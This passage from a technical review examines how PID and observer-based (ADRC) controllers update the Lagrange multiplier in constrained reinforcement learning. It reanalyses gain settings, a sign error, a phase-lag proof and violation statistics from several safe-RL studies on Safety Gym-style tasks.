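Spoor and colleagues conclude that PID control shifts the problem of stability to the choice of gains. That is a fair warning for anyone who wants to use the method without tuning, but the experiment barely tests proportional damping. Gradient ascent used a step size of 0.035, while the PID version used an integral gain of 0.0001, which is 350 times smaller. In the one-number model, that change alone multiplies the damping ratio by about 19. The proportional gain was also 0.0001, which adds only 0.1% to the friction for the policy that starts at a cost of 60. Under the control account, an integrator this slow should produce a smoother λ with or without a proportional term.

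The low gain can also explain the failure on Goal1. At a constant violation of 35, λ grows by 0.0035 per round, so it takes 286 rounds, or 5.7 million time steps, to rise by one unit. When Spoor's group tried fixed multipliers on Goal1, they clustered most of the values between 4 and 7.5, which suggests that the best one lies in that range. Reaching 4 would take about 23 million time steps, or longer if the violation shrank.

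The factor of 350 assumes plain gradient ascent, but the listed settings omit the optimiser for λ. Under Adam, the step would not be proportional to the violation.

The ratio of β to α determines how much a proportional term reduces the multiplier's lag. The current violation counts one extra time in the sum if the two gains are equal, and 100 extra times if β is 100 times α. The next table compares the settings of Stooke's and Spoor's groups with the PID baseline that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues used in January 2026. The last column is a calculation for a cost that oscillates with a period of 100 rounds, and it includes the smoothing weight of 0.95 that all three groups applied to the proportional term.

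| Experiment | α | β | β/α | Reduction in λ's lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stooke and colleagues, DoggoButton1 | 0.01 | 1 | 100 | 32° |
| Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, PID baseline | 0.01 | 0.1 | 10 | 11° |
| Spoor and colleagues | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 1 | 1° |

Without smoothing, the reductions would be 79°, 32° and 4°. The two later studies therefore tested much weaker versions of the correction that worked on DoggoButton1, so their mixed results do not refute the earlier results.

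The violation percentages are also a poor measure of oscillation. A well-tuned integral controller holds the average cost at the limit, so if symmetric noise moves the cost around that average, about half of the measurements will be violations even without oscillation. The 44.7% and 47.3% under gradient ascent are close to that. A steady cost slightly below the limit would give a much lower percentage. Counting starts only when the cost first reaches the limit, so a slower multiplier is measured over a later and probably calmer stretch of training. The table has no measure of spread, so the small difference on Button1 is hard to interpret.

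### Evidence from fixed multipliers and other limits

Spoor and colleagues also ran gradient ascent with limits of 10, 25, 50, 100, 150 and 200. On every task, the cost approached the chosen limit. A fixed multiplier cannot do that, because it does not depend on the limit. This is good evidence for integral action, at least in costs averaged over ten runs.

On every task, the adjusted λ matched or beat the best of the 25 fixed values that Spoor's group tried. Its advantage on Push1 is uncertain because training had not fully converged. Even so, removing all movement in λ would not necessarily improve the final policy.

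Another result from Spoor's group may help explain the missing friction. When they plotted return against cost for policies trained with different multipliers, the relationship was almost a straight line on all four tasks. In the one-number model, friction comes only from curvature, and a straight line has none. This evidence is only suggestive, because the plots compare separately trained policies, whereas friction depends on the curvature during a single policy's training. The group was also unsure whether the straight lines came from the design of the tasks' rewards and costs.

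### A controller designed to reduce lag

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues instead used active disturbance rejection control, which treats everything that affects the cost apart from λ as one unknown disturbance, F. An observer, a calculation that infers a hidden quantity from measured ones, continually estimates F, and the controller sets λ to cancel F. The method also replaces the fixed limit with the gradually tightening target described earlier, here called r.

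The equation for the plant in their main text has the wrong sign. It reads

J_C″ = F + λ

With a plus sign, raising λ would push the cost up. Their controller raises λ when the cost exceeds its target, so each violation would cause a larger one. If we ignore the other terms, a violation would grow by about 38% a round with their gains. An appendix gives the correct form, J_C″ = F − λ, and explains that λ must act as negative feedback. Their final update rule fits this version, so the misprint does not invalidate the experiments.

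Even with the right sign, the equation is an assumption about training. In the equation, λ changes the acceleration of the cost, whereas with plain gradient steps λ directly changes how fast the cost rises or falls, so the unknown F has to account for the difference.

The observer turns out to be a PID controller in another form. It has a gain ω, which sets how fast the estimate follows F, and the controller has two gains of its own, k₁ and k₂. Eliminating the estimate from the equations leaves a PID controller that acts on J_C − r, apart from a correction for the target's acceleration. Its gains are

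- proportional: k₁ + ωk₂
- integral: ωk₁
- derivative: k₂ + ω

The method therefore differs from an ordinary PID multiplier in its moving target and in recalculating ω during training.

That recalculation can produce very large controller gains. The method requires ω to exceed (L₁ − k₁)/k₂, where L₁ is an estimate of how strongly F depends on the cost. With the paper's settings of k₁ = 0.1 and k₂ = 0.01, an L₁ of only 1 would require ω above 90. The proportional, integral and derivative gains would then be about 1, 9 and 90, compared with 0.1, 0.01 and 0.01 in the PID baseline. The paper's table of settings does not list the resulting gains, so part of any improvement could come from a much stronger controller.

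Zhang, Zhang and colleagues also offer a proof that their method has less phase lag, but it contains an error. It gives the phase of iω₁/(iω₁ + ω), where ω₁ is the frequency of the disturbance, as arctan(ω₁/ω). The correct value is arctan(ω/ω₁), so the condition the proof derives does not guarantee a smaller lag. The proof also analyzes the error in estimating F rather than the lag of λ behind the cost. Their training plots don't measure that lag either, because they show return and cost but not λ.

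### Fewer violations on RacecarGoal

The method reduced violations. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested it on RacecarGoal, where a simulated racing car has to reach goals while avoiding hazards. They trained the car using PPO with a cost limit of 25, and ran each method five times.

| Multiplier update | Episodes over the limit | Average cost during training |
|---|---|---|
| Integral | 80.9% ± 19.2 | 54.2 ± 21.0 |
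| PID | 72.3% ± 25.0 | 49.0 ± 18.8 |
| Observer and moving target | 47.1% ± 21.6 | 30.1 ± 12.7 |

If the spreads are standard deviations over the five runs, PID's advantage over integral control is 8.6 points with a standard error of about 14, which could easily be chance. The new method's advantage over integral control is more convincing, at 33.8 points with a standard error of about 13.

In one test of finished policies, a car trained with TRPO had to drive around a circle without leaving it or crossing two walls. Each policy drove for 5,000 steps, and a limit of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000 would allow 125. The policy trained with integral control avoided the walls by driving an ellipse that left the circle, and had 496 unsafe steps. The PID policy had 320 and the new method's policy had 132. An integral controller that had settled should have come close to 125. A result four times as high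 could mean that training stopped during an unsafe part of a swing, or that the controller had never settled. A single drive is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

### The observer and the moving target

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues removed each part of the method in turn on RacecarGoal to find out which mattered. One version kept the moving target but fixed the gains at those of the PID baseline. The other kept the changing observer gain but compared the cost with the fixed limit.

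The complete method broke the limit in 33.1% of episodes, and PID broke it in 79.3%. The two reduced versions broke it in 54.1% and 65.4%, but it is unclear which figure belongs to which version. Two tables list 65.4% for the version without the moving target, while a third table and the accompanying text list 54.1%.

Even so, the version that kept the moving target had the same gains as the PID baseline, so the target alone lowered the violation rate by either 14 or 25 points. The other version does not isolate the observer's effect, because its formula changes the proportional and derivative gains as well as removing the target.

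A test of the target's speed also suggests that gradual tightening helps. With the two slowest settings, 33% and 34% of episodes broke the limit, compared with 49% to 63% for the three faster ones. A fast target soon becomes a fixed limit, so its results should move towards those of ordinary PID control. The moving target keeps large early violations out of the sum, so the benefit fits the idea that stored violations cause overshoot. It does not show that the observer reduced any lag.

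None of these tests includes a measure of spread, and scores vary widely between runs. The complete method scored 47.1% in the main comparison and 33.1% in this one. That 14-point gap is as large as the smaller estimate of the target's effect.

Some of the results for other tasks are also unreliable. The main table's figures for TRPO, DDPG and TD3 on CarPush reappear in the appendix under another task, CarGoal, with some of the methods swapped. The appendix lists different figures for CarPush, so comparisons between these algorithms on CarPush are unreliable.

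### Delay and the choice of gains

The DoggoButton1 runs are the best evidence that damping reduces the swings. They do not reveal why the damping was too weak. For a short delay of τ rounds in the integral term, the friction in the one-number model is approximately

η(a + βc² − αc²τ)

The curvature a adds damping, and the delay reduces it. If adding a proportional term reduces oscillation, the net damping from curvature and delay was too low, but that could mean a long delay, a flat trade-off between reward and cost, or both. None of the three studies varied the age of the cost measurements while keeping everything else the same, so none of them isolated the effect of delay.

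They also give no general rule for choosing gains. Stooke and colleagues solved the part of this problem caused by the units of reward. They multiplied the cost gradient by the ratio of the reward gradient's length to the cost gradient's length, so that a given λ always has the same relative influence. With the same gains, training on PointGoal1 then followed nearly the same course whether they multiplied the rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10. But the rescaling does not correct for differences between tasks in curvature, noise and delay.

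The PID baseline of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues shows how much tuning can matter. With the same gains on every task, its average violation rate under PPO was lower than that of integral control on RacecarGoal and CarButton, but higher on CarCircle (53% against 47%) and RacecarPush (71% against 58%). Their own method also needed tuning. On RacecarGoal, raising k₁ from 0.1 to 1 increased its violation rate from about 30% to 70%.

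They present a sweep of the derivative gain as further evidence that PID control is sensitive. On CarPush, lowering the gain from 0.01 to 0.001 raised the average cost from 35 to 121. The change in gain is unlikely to have caused this, because its effect on λ is small. If the cost rose by 50 between updates, the derivative term would add 0.5 to λ at the larger gain and 0.05 at the smaller one. Variation between runs is a more plausible explanation, and they report no spreads for the sweep.

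A controller that predicts the effect of λ might need less tuning by hand. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues report that, on classical control tasks, their predictive controller gave a feasible region up to 7.2% larger than PID control did, at a similar average reward. That result concerns the safety of the trained policies, so testing the diagnosis would require comparing the swings during training.
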